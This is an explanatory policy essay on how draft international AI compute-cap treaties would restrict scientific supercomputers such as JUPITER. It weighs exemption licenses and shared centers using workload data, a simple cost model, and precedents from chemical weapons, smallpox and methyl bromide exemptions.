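# Licensed exemptions and shared international computing centers for science under compute caps

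## Compute caps and the scientific computers they would catch

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing that anyone may use to train an AI model, or on the size or speed of the computers that could do the training. Several groups of researchers and campaigners have drafted international agreements around such caps. They think much stronger AI could cause a catastrophe, and they chose to limit computing because hardware is the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily find and count. As of December 2026, no government has adopted any of these drafts and no compute cap is in force.

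Caps on hardware would also restrict computers that have little to do with AI companies. Many of the largest machines for weather, climate, physics and chemistry now use thousands of the same chips that train chatbots, connected by the same kind of fast network, so a rule based on the number of chips and the network connecting them would cover both. One remedy is an exemption license, which would allow a named machine to exceed the cap for approved science under certain conditions. A computing center with such a license, called an exempt center, might belong to several countries and have foreign inspectors on site. Nobody has yet drafted a detailed plan for such a center, so most of its design has to be inferred from the draft treaties and from older arrangements for sharing and policing large machines.

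### Units and terms

FLOP is the total number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) in a computation, and FLOP/s is how many a computer performs each second. A machine that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s for a million seconds, or about twelve days, performs 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP as a rough proxy for what a trained model might be able to do, and FLOP/s as a measure of how much training a cluster could handle.

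A chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it processes. Climate and physics codes mostly work with 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits. AI training can use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and chips designed for AI process these many times faster than 64-bit numbers. The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

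Chips sit in servers, or nodes, and a computer's interconnect is the network that joins its chips and nodes. A cluster cap is a compute cap that limits how many chips an owner may join together, or how fast the links between them may be. Any agreement would also need an inspectorate, an international body that checks that parties comply. The inspectors' main concern would be breakout, a state's open or secret use of its computing capacity for AI training that the agreement forbids. Breakout time is the time from the decision to break out to the completion of a forbidden model. A big exempt center could shorten it for the host state, the country where the center is located.

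### Why simulations and AI training need the same network

Suppose an engineer wants to know how heat spreads through a square metal plate. The program lays a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points over the plate and stores a temperature u for each point. At every time step it updates each point from its four neighbors:

u_new(i, j) = u(i, j) + k × [u(i+1, j) + u(i−1, j) + u(i, j+1) + u(i, j−1) − 4 × u(i, j)]

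Here k depends on the metal, the spacing of the points and the length of the step. If the plate is split among four nodes, each holds a quarter, or 500 by 500 points. A node already has every number the formula needs for points away from the cuts. For points along its two cut edges, it also needs the temperatures just across the cut, and its neighbors need the ones on its side. So after every step each node sends 1,000 values, receives 1,000, and cannot start the next step until they arrive.

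Adding nodes makes the problem worse. If the same plate is split among 10,000 nodes, each holds only 100 points, but a typical node still sends 40 values per step. The arithmetic per node falls by a factor of 2,500, but the traffic per node falls by a factor of only 25, and the delay before a message arrives stays the same. On slow links, the nodes would spend nearly all their time waiting.

Weather, ocean and fluid-flow models have this structure in three dimensions, with many more quantities at each point. Tightly coupled science consists of simulations whose parts must exchange data at every step, so they need one large, fast-linked machine. A chemist who tests thousands of molecules individually doesn't need such a machine, because the jobs can run on separate small clusters.

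In a large AI training run, each chip processes its own share of the data, and then all the chips must combine their corrections to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) before the next step can begin. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that with the algorithms of 2025, training takes much more bandwidth than inference (running a finished model), so chips connected by low-bandwidth cables can in effect do inference but not training. That makes a slow interconnect an attractive safeguard, but it would also cripple the heat-plate program.

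### JUPITER as a test case

JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in western Germany, shows how far a large scientific machine is from the proposed limits. It was the first European computer to reach 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic on the standard Linpack benchmark. It has about 24,000 GH200 chips, each combining an H100-class processor with a general-purpose one. Its theoretical peak at 16 bits is 24,000 × 989 trillion, or about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which makes it roughly 24,000 H100-equivalents. Each node has four of the chips and about 800 Gbit/s of network connections. Climate modelers, physicists and people who train AI models use the machine.

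Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote one of the most detailed drafts. They define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, provided the chips sit in one place, work on jobs together, or have more than 25 Gbit/s of bandwidth between servers. They list "every supercomputer" as an example. JUPITER has about 1,500 times the threshold capacity and about 32 times the threshold bandwidth. The capacity threshold also matters for much smaller clusters. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

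The line is so low because of the draft's limits on training. AI developers would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and get it approved, and runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned. (For further training of models that predate the agreement, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.) Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the line would therefore take a long time to break the ban.

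Scher and colleagues would let a large cluster covered by the agreement stay where it is, under its existing owner, as long as the facility is declared and open to monitoring. Each country would submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days of the agreement's start, listing their locations, serial numbers and interconnects, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval from the inspectorate, named the Coalition Technical Body in the draft. Monitors would check chip use continuously on site.

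Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a science center's problems would start with the powers that accompany monitoring. The technical body could restrict the bandwidth and latency between chips, the speed at which they run, and the numerical precision of their operations. If it could not establish what the chips were doing, it could require the owner to switch them off. Countries should also try not to house AI chips alongside other computer hardware. This fits JUPITER poorly because each of its modules combines the two, though Scher and colleagues concede that the separation isn't strictly necessary. JUPITER could therefore exist without special permission, and an exemption would relieve it of operating restrictions.

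MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the same team, says thresholds should not be so low that they interfere with non-AI computing. The training thresholds meet that aim, but the cluster definition does not, at least for anyone with a supercomputer.

### What the other drafts would limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and finds numerical thresholds in four. These thresholds limit different things, so they are not directly comparable.

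Miotti's early treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), limits only the total computation behind an AI system, counted in 32-bit operations. States would regulate development above 10^21 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^24. They would also report the locations of their large concentrations of advanced chips, but the text sets no limit on a machine's speed or size. Miotti and colleagues went further in *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent artificial superintelligence for twenty years. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, that plan also limits processing speed, with licensing above 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibition above 10^19.

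The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out an example policy in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*. Its best-known limits are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for inference, the rate at which a running AI system may compute. Koopmanschap and Barten put the inference limit in the same row as the 10^19 FLOP/s ceiling from *A Narrow Path*, but it would not cover a climate model, which is not an AI system. A lower threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s matters more for JUPITER. Chips in a fast-linked cluster capable of that speed would need a higher level of verification, including regular permission from a remote "governor" that receives data about their use and requests for more computation.

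| Draft | What the figure limits | Above the figure | JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Cluster size: 16 H100-equivalents | Declaration and monitoring | About 1,500 times over |
| Scher and colleagues | Training: 10^22 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | Applies only to AI training |
| Scher and colleagues | Training: 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Applies only to AI training |
| Miotti | Training: 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP (32-bit) | Regulation, then ban | Applies only to AI training |
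| *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | Processing speed: 10^17 FLOP/s | License | About 240 times over at 16 bits |
| *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | Processing speed: 10^19 FLOP/s | Ban | About 2.4 times over at 16 bits |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Fast-linked cluster: 10^18 FLOP/s | Extra verification and regular permission | About 24 times over at 16 bits |
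| *Keep the Future Human* | Training: 10^27 FLOP | Ban | Applies only to AI training |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Inference: 10^20 FLOP/s | Ban | Below the limit, even if all of it ran AI |

A fourth group, Al Ramiah and colleagues, cites 10^25 FLOP as a possible initial ceiling on training and 10^20 FLOP/s as a figure that regulatory proposals use for cluster capacity. JUPITER would fall comfortably below the capacity figure.

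Only one listed limit, the upper one in *A Narrow Path*, would ban JUPITER outright, and even that depends on the number format, which the listing does not specify. JUPITER exceeds the limit at 16 bits, but its measured 64-bit speed is only a tenth of the permitted maximum. *Keep the Future Human* also sets its limit of 10^18 FLOP/s without specifying a format, and JUPITER's 64-bit speed is almost exactly that. Scher and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by rating chips mainly at 16 bits. This is probably the right choice for a treaty about AI, since a state planning a breakout would use the short formats, but it also makes scientific machines look more than twenty times faster than they are at most of their work.

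FLOP thresholds already appear in AI regulation. The EU's AI Act has one, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to register models above 10^26 FLOP. These rules impose duties on developers of large models but still allow them to train those models.

### Three limits an exemption could lift

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) separates caps on total operations from caps on hardware capacity. For scientists, it helps to divide hardware caps further, because a center could have as many chips as it wants and still be useless for running a weather model.

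A cap on cluster size is the simplest to describe. It limits how many chips or FLOP/s one computer may have. An exemption would raise the limit for a named machine.

A limit on interconnect speed lets the owner keep all the chips but slows the traffic between them. Koopmanschap and Barten find restrictions on bandwidth or latency in five of their eight proposals. *Keep the Future Human* describes a variant that uses a limited set of allow-listed connections to hold down the speed at which a model runs. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more concrete design. The operator would regroup its chips into "pods" of restricted size and throttle the traffic leaving each pod, making it too expensive to train a model ten or more times larger than today's frontier models. This is harmless to the heat plate simulation while the whole grid fits inside one pod,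 but once the grid spans two, every time step has to wait for the throttled link. An exemption would therefore have to cover the network as well as the chip count.

A limit on total training FLOP works differently because it applies only to AI models. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters. A climate simulation doesn't do this, so JUPITER could run one for twelve days, performing 10^24 operations, without violating the ban. Scientists who train their own neural networks, to forecast the weather for example, would be subject to the limit, but the draft lets the technical body grant carve-outs for some specialized uses.

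Under the drafts' definitions, an exemption for simulations could lift the cluster and interconnect limits and leave the training ban fully in force, although none of the drafts states this. Such an exemption would remove a physical barrier to banned training. Even without inspection, training a model to the 10^24 threshold takes two years on sixteen chips. On JUPITER, under the same assumptions, it would take about half a day. Exempt computers would therefore need inspection to prevent the training that a shortage of chips hinders elsewhere.

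The proposed thresholds would probably not stay fixed either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch would fall at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two after two years, and ordinary departmental computers would need exemptions too. To keep the threshold from falling, they propose restricting research on better training methods. Using hardware limits to slow that research would also hurt science. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* projects that by 2028, on current trends, the median new technique will take around 1,000 H100s to develop, so a cap low enough to block half of such work would have to be about a twenty-fourth of JUPITER's size.

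## What a cap would cost researchers and how much an exemption would restore

A cluster cap would barely affect some research groups, because their work consists of many small, separate jobs. But a group that simulates the airflow through a whole jet engine needs a single large machine and may have to drop the project without one.

That second group's computing power would fall about a thousandfold. Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, although they would let larger clusters run under monitoring. If a stricter rule limited every unlicensed cluster to that size, each would have about 1 petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) in 64-bit arithmetic, compared with about 1 exaFLOP/s, or 1,000 petaFLOP/s, on JUPITER. A simulation that takes a day on JUPITER would take almost three years on the smaller cluster.

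Weather and climate modelers could adapt by using a coarser grid. Halving the distance between grid points in both horizontal directions quadruples the number of points. The time step also has to halve to keep the calculation stable, so the model needs eight times as much arithmetic. Because the arithmetic grows with the cube of the resolution, a machine 1,000 times slower would need a grid ten times coarser to finish in the same time. JUPITER can run weather and climate models at kilometer scale, according to EUbusiness. A capped cluster with the same deadline would be limited to a grid of about ten kilometers, which is too coarse to simulate individual thunderstorms.

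Other fields have no such fallback. Rommie Amaro's group at the University of California, San Diego won 1,228,800 node-hours for 2026 on the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee to study a protein on the surface of HIV, according to OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge facility that runs the machine. A node-hour is one node working for one hour. Frontier has about 9,600 nodes and a peak speed of 2 exaFLOP/s, so the award amounts to a little over five days of the entire machine. Sixteen H100s have the 64-bit speed of about five Frontier nodes, so the project would take 27 years on them.

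### How much computing goes to large jobs

Most jobs at a supercomputing center are small, but the few large ones use much of the computing time. On ARCHER2, Britain's national supercomputer, jobs on more than 64 nodes made up 1 percent of jobs in July 2026 but used 25 percent of the charged node-hours. Two jobs, each on more than 2,000 nodes, used 1 percent of the hours. These figures come from ARCHER2's *Monthly Reporting* (2026), which appears to count job sizes in hardware threads, 256 to a node.

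*NERSC-10 Workload Analysis* (Austin, Bhimji and colleagues, 2020) found a heavier tail of large jobs in 2018 at NERSC, a US Department of Energy center in California with thousands of users. Frontier's workload is the most weighted toward large jobs because its operator, OLCF, looks for projects that need most of the machine. In 2024, OLCF aimed to give at least 35 percent of node-hours to jobs requesting a fifth or more of the nodes, and reached 57.55 percent.

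| Machine and period | Job size | Share of node-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER2, July 2026 | More than 16 nodes | 43% | ARCHER2 |
| ARCHER2, July 2026 | More than 64 nodes | 25% | ARCHER2 |
| ARCHER2, July 2026 | More than 128 nodes | 6% | ARCHER2 |
| NERSC, 2018 | 16 nodes or more | 77% | Austin and colleagues |
| NERSC, 2018 | 256 nodes or more | 41% | Austin and colleagues |
| NERSC, 2018 | 1,024 nodes or more | 25% | Austin and colleagues |
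| Frontier, 2024 | A fifth of the machine or more (about 1,900 nodes) | 58% | OLCF |

The nodes that ran NERSC's largest jobs in 2018 peaked at about 3 trillion FLOP/s each, so sixteen H100s match roughly 350 of them. A cap at that level would rule out jobs on 1,024 nodes or more and some of the jobs on 256 to 1,023 nodes. Considering speed alone, it would have ruled out between 25 and 41 percent of NERSC's work.

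Memory is a tighter limit. Each of those nodes had about 96 GB and an H100 has 80 GB, so sixteen H100s have only as much memory as 13 of the old nodes. Many jobs could manage with less, since only about a quarter of the NERSC workload used more than half of its nodes' memory, according to Austin and colleagues. Programs can also store some data in a server's slower main memory. Even so, the memory limit could raise the share out of reach to more than half.

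Other considerations lower the estimate. A job that occupies many nodes may be a bundle of independent runs. One of the 2026 projects that OLCF describes will use machine learning to build huge ensembles of weather extremes, and the members of an ensemble can generally run on separate clusters. A NASA project on the flow inside turbines probably can't be split up this way. Many large jobs are also short. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) reports that jobs using several nodes on Perlmutter, NERSC's newer GPU machine, typically last one to three hours. The cap of 16 H100-equivalents is about 50 of Perlmutter's chips, so a two-hour job on 200 chips would take about eight hours, which is annoying but bearable.

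Older records show how much these shares vary with the machine and the year. *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017) found that the biggest 3 percent of jobs on the ordinary nodes of Blue Waters, a large US machine of the 2010s, used 90 percent of the node-hours. It ranked jobs by total node-hours, so some of the biggest may have run for a long time on few nodes. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) found that single-node jobs grew from 5 percent of use in 2011 to 21 percent in 2017 across the computers funded by the US National Science Foundation.

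As chips get faster, the same problem also needs fewer of them. Around 2006, researchers needed 256 nodes of an Altix supercomputer to simulate a small virus of about a million atoms, and they now routinely do it on a single Frontier node, according to OLCF (2026). If a fixed cap limited the number of chips, more of today's science would therefore fit under it every year, but Scher and colleagues count computing capacity, so better chips would not help much. Researchers have also moved on to bigger problems, such as a turbulence simulation on Frontier with 35 trillion grid points.

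### Demand for the machines that exist

Scientists already compete hard for time on large machines. INCITE is the main program for access to the US Department of Energy's largest open-science computers. For 2026, it received 143 proposals requesting a total of more than 141 million node-hours and accepted 75 of them, or 52 percent, OLCF reports. For 2024, it accepted 75 of 108, or 69 percent, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. Acceptance rates understate the shortage because winners may get less time than they request. Berkeley Lab noted that applicants for 2020 requested more than three times the hours INCITE planned to award.

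Research computing is also oversubscribed in Australia, where a national scheme that shares out time on the country's two main research supercomputers drew 245 applications in one round. Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power* reports that demand was nearly three times the available hours.

In Europe the main route to the largest machines is EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating countries. By late 2024 it had awarded 63 million node-hours to 75 projects through its Extreme Scale calls and 26 million to 189 projects through its Regular calls, according to EuroHPC JU. The biggest projects got 70 percent of the time from all its main calls. Around 2025, some 70 to 80 percent of Regular proposals succeeded, a much higher rate than INCITE's. By the end of 2025, EuroHPC had awarded more than 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects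 (EuroHPC JU 2025). Its board approved the winners of an eighth Extreme Scale round in November 2026.

Large machines can also have unused computing time. SuperMUC-NG Phase 2, near Munich, "still has plenty available budget", according to LRZ's *GCS regular project on SuperMUC-NG*, and applicants typically get access within about eight weeks. But their programs must run on its GPUs and use all four in each node. An exempt center might likewise have spare hours that many scientists can't use until they rewrite their code.

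If a cap closed two of every three large machines in a program like INCITE, and the remaining machines took projects of the same size as before, 25 of the 143 proposals would succeed instead of 75. The cap would account for those 50 lost projects, but not for the other 68 rejections, which INCITE would have made anyway.

### A simple cost model

The loss can be written as a share of the computing work that scientists would have done without the cap:

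loss = s × u + s × (1 − u) × c

Here s is the share of the work that needs a large machine, and u is the fraction of that work that no exempt center can serve. The rest, 1 − u, moves to an exempt center but loses a fraction c of its output to delays and extra labor. The fraction c is the sum of the losses from queueing, applications, porting code to a different kind of computer, and moving data.

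The records give a rough idea of these four burdens. An INCITE application takes four months to review. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* lists a maximum wait of six months for a decision on Extreme Scale access and four for Regular access. Moving a petabyte of data over a 10 Gbit/s connection takes about nine days. One NERSC machine wrote around 0.6 petabytes on a typical day in 2018, although users would not need to transfer all of it.

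Porting is probably the largest of the four for groups that have to do it. Austin and colleagues estimated that in 2018, by their count eight years after the Blue Waters installation, programs behind 43 percent of NERSC's workload ran well on GPUs. Programs behind another 10 percent, including the climate models E3SM and CESM and the weather model WRF, would have taken major effort to port. E3SM's developers have since moved much of that model to GPUs. Users needed about 18 months to adjust even to a new type of ordinary processor, which is a smaller change.

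Suppose 40 percent of the work needs a large machine. This figure and the other inputs are invented. With no exemption, u is 100 percent, which assumes that a coarser or slower version of a large simulation is worthless. With national licenses, most countries keep the machines they have, so u is 15 percent. Queueing and applications each add 2 percentage points to c, and porting and data transfer each add half a point, so c is 5 percent.

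A few shared centers provide less capacity, and most users have to move. Suppose u is 40 percent, half of the work that moves needs porting, and each affected project loses half its output for 18 months of a five-year license. Porting then reduces output by 0.5 × 0.5 × 18/60, or 7.5 percent. If queueing takes another 5 percent, applications 5 percent and data transfer 2.5 percent, c is 20 percent. The loss is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.208, or about 21 percent of all the work.

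| Regime (invented inputs) | Unserved, u | Friction, c | Loss if s is 25% | Loss if s is 40% | Loss if s is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 100% | None | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| National licenses | 15% | 5% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| A few shared centers | 40% | 20% | 13% | 21% | 31% |

With these inputs, national licenses restore about four-fifths of what the cap takes away and shared centers about half. National licenses would also require inspectors to watch many more machines, and the model leaves out that burden.

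The shared centers do worse mainly because they are too small. Halving all their friction would reduce the loss only from 21 to 18 percent of the work, while building enough capacity to bring u down to 15 percent would reduce it to 13 percent. A planner trying to protect science should therefore fund more nodes before simplifying the application forms. This ranking could change if porting is much harder than assumed.

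The value of s matters as much as the choice of regime, and it is the hardest input to measure. Figures from national centers are too high for science as a whole, because most small jobs run on departmental clusters that these records omit. Computing hours are also a crude measure, because losing the world's only kilometer-scale climate simulation may matter more than losing the same number of hours of routine chemistry.

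### Work that shared centers serve badly

Daily weather forecasting is a poor match for a center that allocates computing time by competition. Research jobs can usually wait in a queue until the next day, but forecast models have to start at set times each day, using the latest observations. A run that finishes six hours late is nearly worthless because airports, shipping and flood services need the results in time to act on them.

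Forecasters also need more reliability than a research center normally offers. OLCF reports that Frontier was available for 98.49 percent of 2024, above its target of 85 percent. It was still unavailable for about five and a half days, and a weather service that ran four forecasts a day would have missed about 22 of them, so weather services like to have a second computer ready to take over.

Small clusters can do part of the work of weather forecasting. Forecasters run a model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions to estimate the forecast's uncertainty, and each run could use its own cluster if it finished on time at an acceptable resolution. Some weather services now use neural networks that need only a few chips once trained. But these networks learn from past weather records that physics-based models help produce, so they don't remove the need for large simulations.

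Reserved time would help forecasters. EuroHPC JU can give computing time free of charge, without a competitive call, to initiatives that the EU considers strategic. One is Destination Earth, which builds detailed digital models of the planet's weather and climate. An October 2026 decision in EuroHPC JU's *Documents* endorses its access for 2027 and 2028. But a yearly allotment of hours doesn't guarantee that nodes are available at six every morning, so a forecaster would also need the right to interrupt other jobs and a second center as backup.

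A separate operational license seems better for national weather services. It would cover a service's own pair of machines and limit them to named forecasting programs on a published timetable. No draft treaty spells out such a license, so this is an inference from what forecasters need.

Companies may not want foreign staff or inspectors near the design of a new engine or drug. They use little of the time at some public centers. Industrial projects accounted for 0.7 percent of ARCHER2's charged node-hours in July 2026, for example. Oak Ridge is more popular with companies, with 175 industrial projects in five years, according to Shankar (2025). Neither figure includes the computing that oil companies and other large users do on their own supercomputers, which a cap would also restrict.

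Companies can have trouble getting access to supercomputers even without a treaty. TechCentral.ie's *Red tape and complex funding model leave Germany’s Jupiter supercomputer underused* (2026), citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, reports that lengthy approval procedures brought company use of JUPITER to a standstill. One response is to give industry a separate machine with its own license and secrecy rules. EuroHPC has been trying to buy one. EuroHPC JU's *News* announced an invitation to bid on a machine in Italy called INNOVATE, but in November 2026 EuroHPC's board cancelled that tender and approved a new one for an industrial-grade supercomputer.

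People who write new simulation programs need brief, frequent access at short notice. They can find most bugs on a capped cluster, but some problems show up only when thousands of nodes exchange data. EuroHPC has a separate route for developers to test and optimize code on its machines before they apply for a large award, with a deadline every month or so and decisions in about three weeks (EuroHPC JU, 2025). An exempt center could copy this using little computing time, since a full-scale test may last only minutes. But it would have to approve code that changes every day, which is awkward if the license covers only named programs.

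Researchers in countries without a center can already apply to INCITE, which is open to researchers anywhere, and Oak Ridge has users from 25 countries. They can log in remotely, but they may have slow data links and no local experts to help with porting. Remote support, such as the open video consultation LRZ holds every Wednesday afternoon, makes up for some of this. A shared center could also set aside porting help and storage for these groups, so that they can analyze results on its machines and download only the summaries. The bigger worry is that a host state could stop admitting them. Today a group that loses access to one country's machine can apply to another's, but with only a few exempt centers it might have nowhere else to apply.

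## What a license to exceed the cap would say

Forecasters who need the same nodes every morning would want that guaranteed in writing, and foreign researchers who fear losing access would want a written guarantee too. The exemption license is the natural place for both. Its drafters could borrow from older agreements that ban something dangerous but let a few approved users keep it. Judging by those agreements, the most important clauses are one that fixes the size of the exemption and one that ends it on a set date unless other countries renew it.

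### What the AI drafts already allow

Scher and colleagues provide for several kinds of leniency, though none of them quite amounts to an exemption for a big scientific computer.

Under Article IV of the draft, the technical body may authorize carveouts from the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that its Director-General considers safe. A carveout could permit a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It wouldn't help someone who wants to run an ocean model on 8,000 chips, because that isn't AI training.

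Article VIII restricts AI research but allows application-specific work that doesn't advance general capabilities. Scher and colleagues name climate modeling, drug discovery and materials science among the fields they want to encourage. This exemption covers what scientists study but not the hardware they use, so a climate scientist could be free to study anything about the climate and still have to do it on a throttled machine.

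Article VII is more useful because the technical body would adjust its monitoring of each cluster according to the likelihood of AI use and the site's sensitivity for national security. Sensitive sites might get more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues are thinking mainly of militaries and intelligence agencies, whose computers may exceed 16 H100-equivalents for reasons unrelated to AI, but the same reasoning applies to a weather service. They also worry that other countries would see the different treatment as unfair.

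Under the same article, the technical body "may" restrict bandwidth, speed and precision. It could therefore leave a climate machine unrestricted, then restrict it a month later. A license would replace that discretion with a commitment for a fixed period, which matters a great deal to anyone about to spend hundreds of millions of euros on a computer.

The license would also need to waive Article V's aim of keeping AI chips apart from other hardware. The START I arms treaty kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make verification easier, but Scher and colleagues accept that separating the hardware in mixed data centers could be more trouble than monitoring the centers as they are.

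All of these permissions depend on the United States and China. They would start as the only members of the Executive Council that oversees the technical body, and each could veto any of the technical body's decisions. A German climate center would get permission only if neither country vetoed it. The United States could also block the technical body from withdrawing an American machine's permission.

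*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads this power more widely. Its council has 15 members, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A carveout needs a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, so the permanent five couldn't block one if all the others supported it. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may also go ahead if the agency hasn't responded within 30 days. The agency can extend that deadline as often as it likes, but applicants can appeal excessive delays. However, this draft's article on research has no paragraph that protects climate modeling.

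### Three older exemptions

| | Most restricted chemicals | Smallpox virus | Methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection | Research under WHO review | Uses with no feasible alternative |
| Limit | One tonne per country | Two laboratories | A tonnage for each use |
| Who approves | The country itself | World Health Assembly | Meeting of the treaty's parties |
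| End date | None | Set, postponed, then dropped | Usually after one year |
| Record | 28 facilities in 24 countries in 2024 | Still two laboratories | 16,050 tonnes for 2005, 2.85 for 2025 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts nerve agents, mustard gas and a few toxins on Schedule 1, its most restricted list. *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the rules. Each country may hold a total of one tonne and must do most of its production at a single small facility. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 liters, the larger vessels together may not exceed 500 liters, and the production line must not be set up for continuous operation. These equipment limits make it slow to produce more than the permitted tonne, much as a limit on a cluster's size slows training.

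A country chooses and approves its own facility, but it has to send the inspectorate a technical description, with diagrams and an equipment inventory, at least 180 days before operations begin. It also has to sign an agreement on how inspections will work. Every year it declares its plans in advance and reports the previous year's production.

The OPCW, which carries out inspections under the convention, counted 28 Schedule 1 facilities of all types at the end of 2024 (OPCW 2025). Inspectors visited 11 of them that year, or 39 percent, compared with 3 percent of ordinary chemical plants. They recorded no uncertainties in any of their 200 industrial inspections, although after 108 of them they recommended that the country add information to its declarations. OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) lists 21 of the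 24 countries with such facilities as having filed their plans for 2026 on time. They include countries that distrust one another, among them the United States, China, Iran, India and Pakistan. Inspectors visited Britain's single small facility, at the Porton Down defense laboratory, in 2023, according to the *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

The small size of the exemption explains much of this good record. If all 193 parties held their full tonne, the total would be less than 0.3 percent of the 70,494 tonnes of declared agents that inspectors have seen destroyed. But JUPITER, a single supercomputer, could perform a banned training run in about half a day, so letting each country approve its own exempt machine would be much riskier than letting it approve its own chemistry laboratory.

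The smallpox exemption limits where live virus may be kept. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two sites. Only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and a Russian institute in Siberia, known as Vector, may now keep live virus, and no third laboratory has been added. A WHO committee reviews their research, and WHO teams inspect the buildings. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, set a destruction date of June 1999, then moved it to 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 let both laboratories continue without a fixed date. Reviews in 2011 and 2014 didn't lead to a new date.

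Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, buildings and stored food, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it for most uses by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. After those dates, a grower needed a critical-use exemption. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, an exemption required that losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and that there was no technically and economically feasible alternative acceptable for health and the environment.

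In the United States, growers applied to EPA, and the government decided how much to request. The protocol's expert panel evaluated the request, the parties approved an amount, and EPA wrote a rule to distribute it. According to EPA, each round took up to three years. The permissions set amounts for narrow uses. The Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) lists 9.3 tonnes for hot peppers in Japan, 2.057 tonnes for pasta factories in Canada and 40.854 tonnes for dry-cured ham in the United States.

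The amounts up to 2024 in the table below come from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) by TEAP, the protocol's expert panel. The 2025 figure comes from a decision published by the Ozone Secretariat. The EU counts as one party.

| Year | Approved for developed countries (tonnes) | Approved for developing countries (tonnes) | Parties with an exemption |
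|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | Ban not yet in force | 8 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | Ban not yet in force | 8 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | Ban not yet in force | 7 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | Ban not yet in force | 6 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | Ban not yet in force | 5 |
| 2010 | 3,867 | Ban not yet in force | 5 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | Ban not yet in force | 4 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | Ban not yet in force | 4 |
| 2013 | 611 | Ban not yet in force | 4 |
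| 2014 | 484 | Ban not yet in force | 3 |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 | 6 |
| 2016 | 270 | 388 | 7 |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 | 5 |
| 2018 | 35 | 210 | 5 |
| 2019 | 34 | 82 | 4 |
| 2020 | 34 | 55 | 4 |
| 2021 | 34 | 36 | 4 |
| 2022 | 34 | 10 | 3 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 | 3 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 | 1 |

### What made the exemptions shrink or last

Outright refusals explain only a little of the fall in methyl bromide. Developed countries requested 18,704 tonnes for 2005, in more than 140 nominations, and the parties approved 86 percent of it. Requests then fell, and in every year from 2006 to 2019 developed countries together requested less than the parties had approved for the year before.

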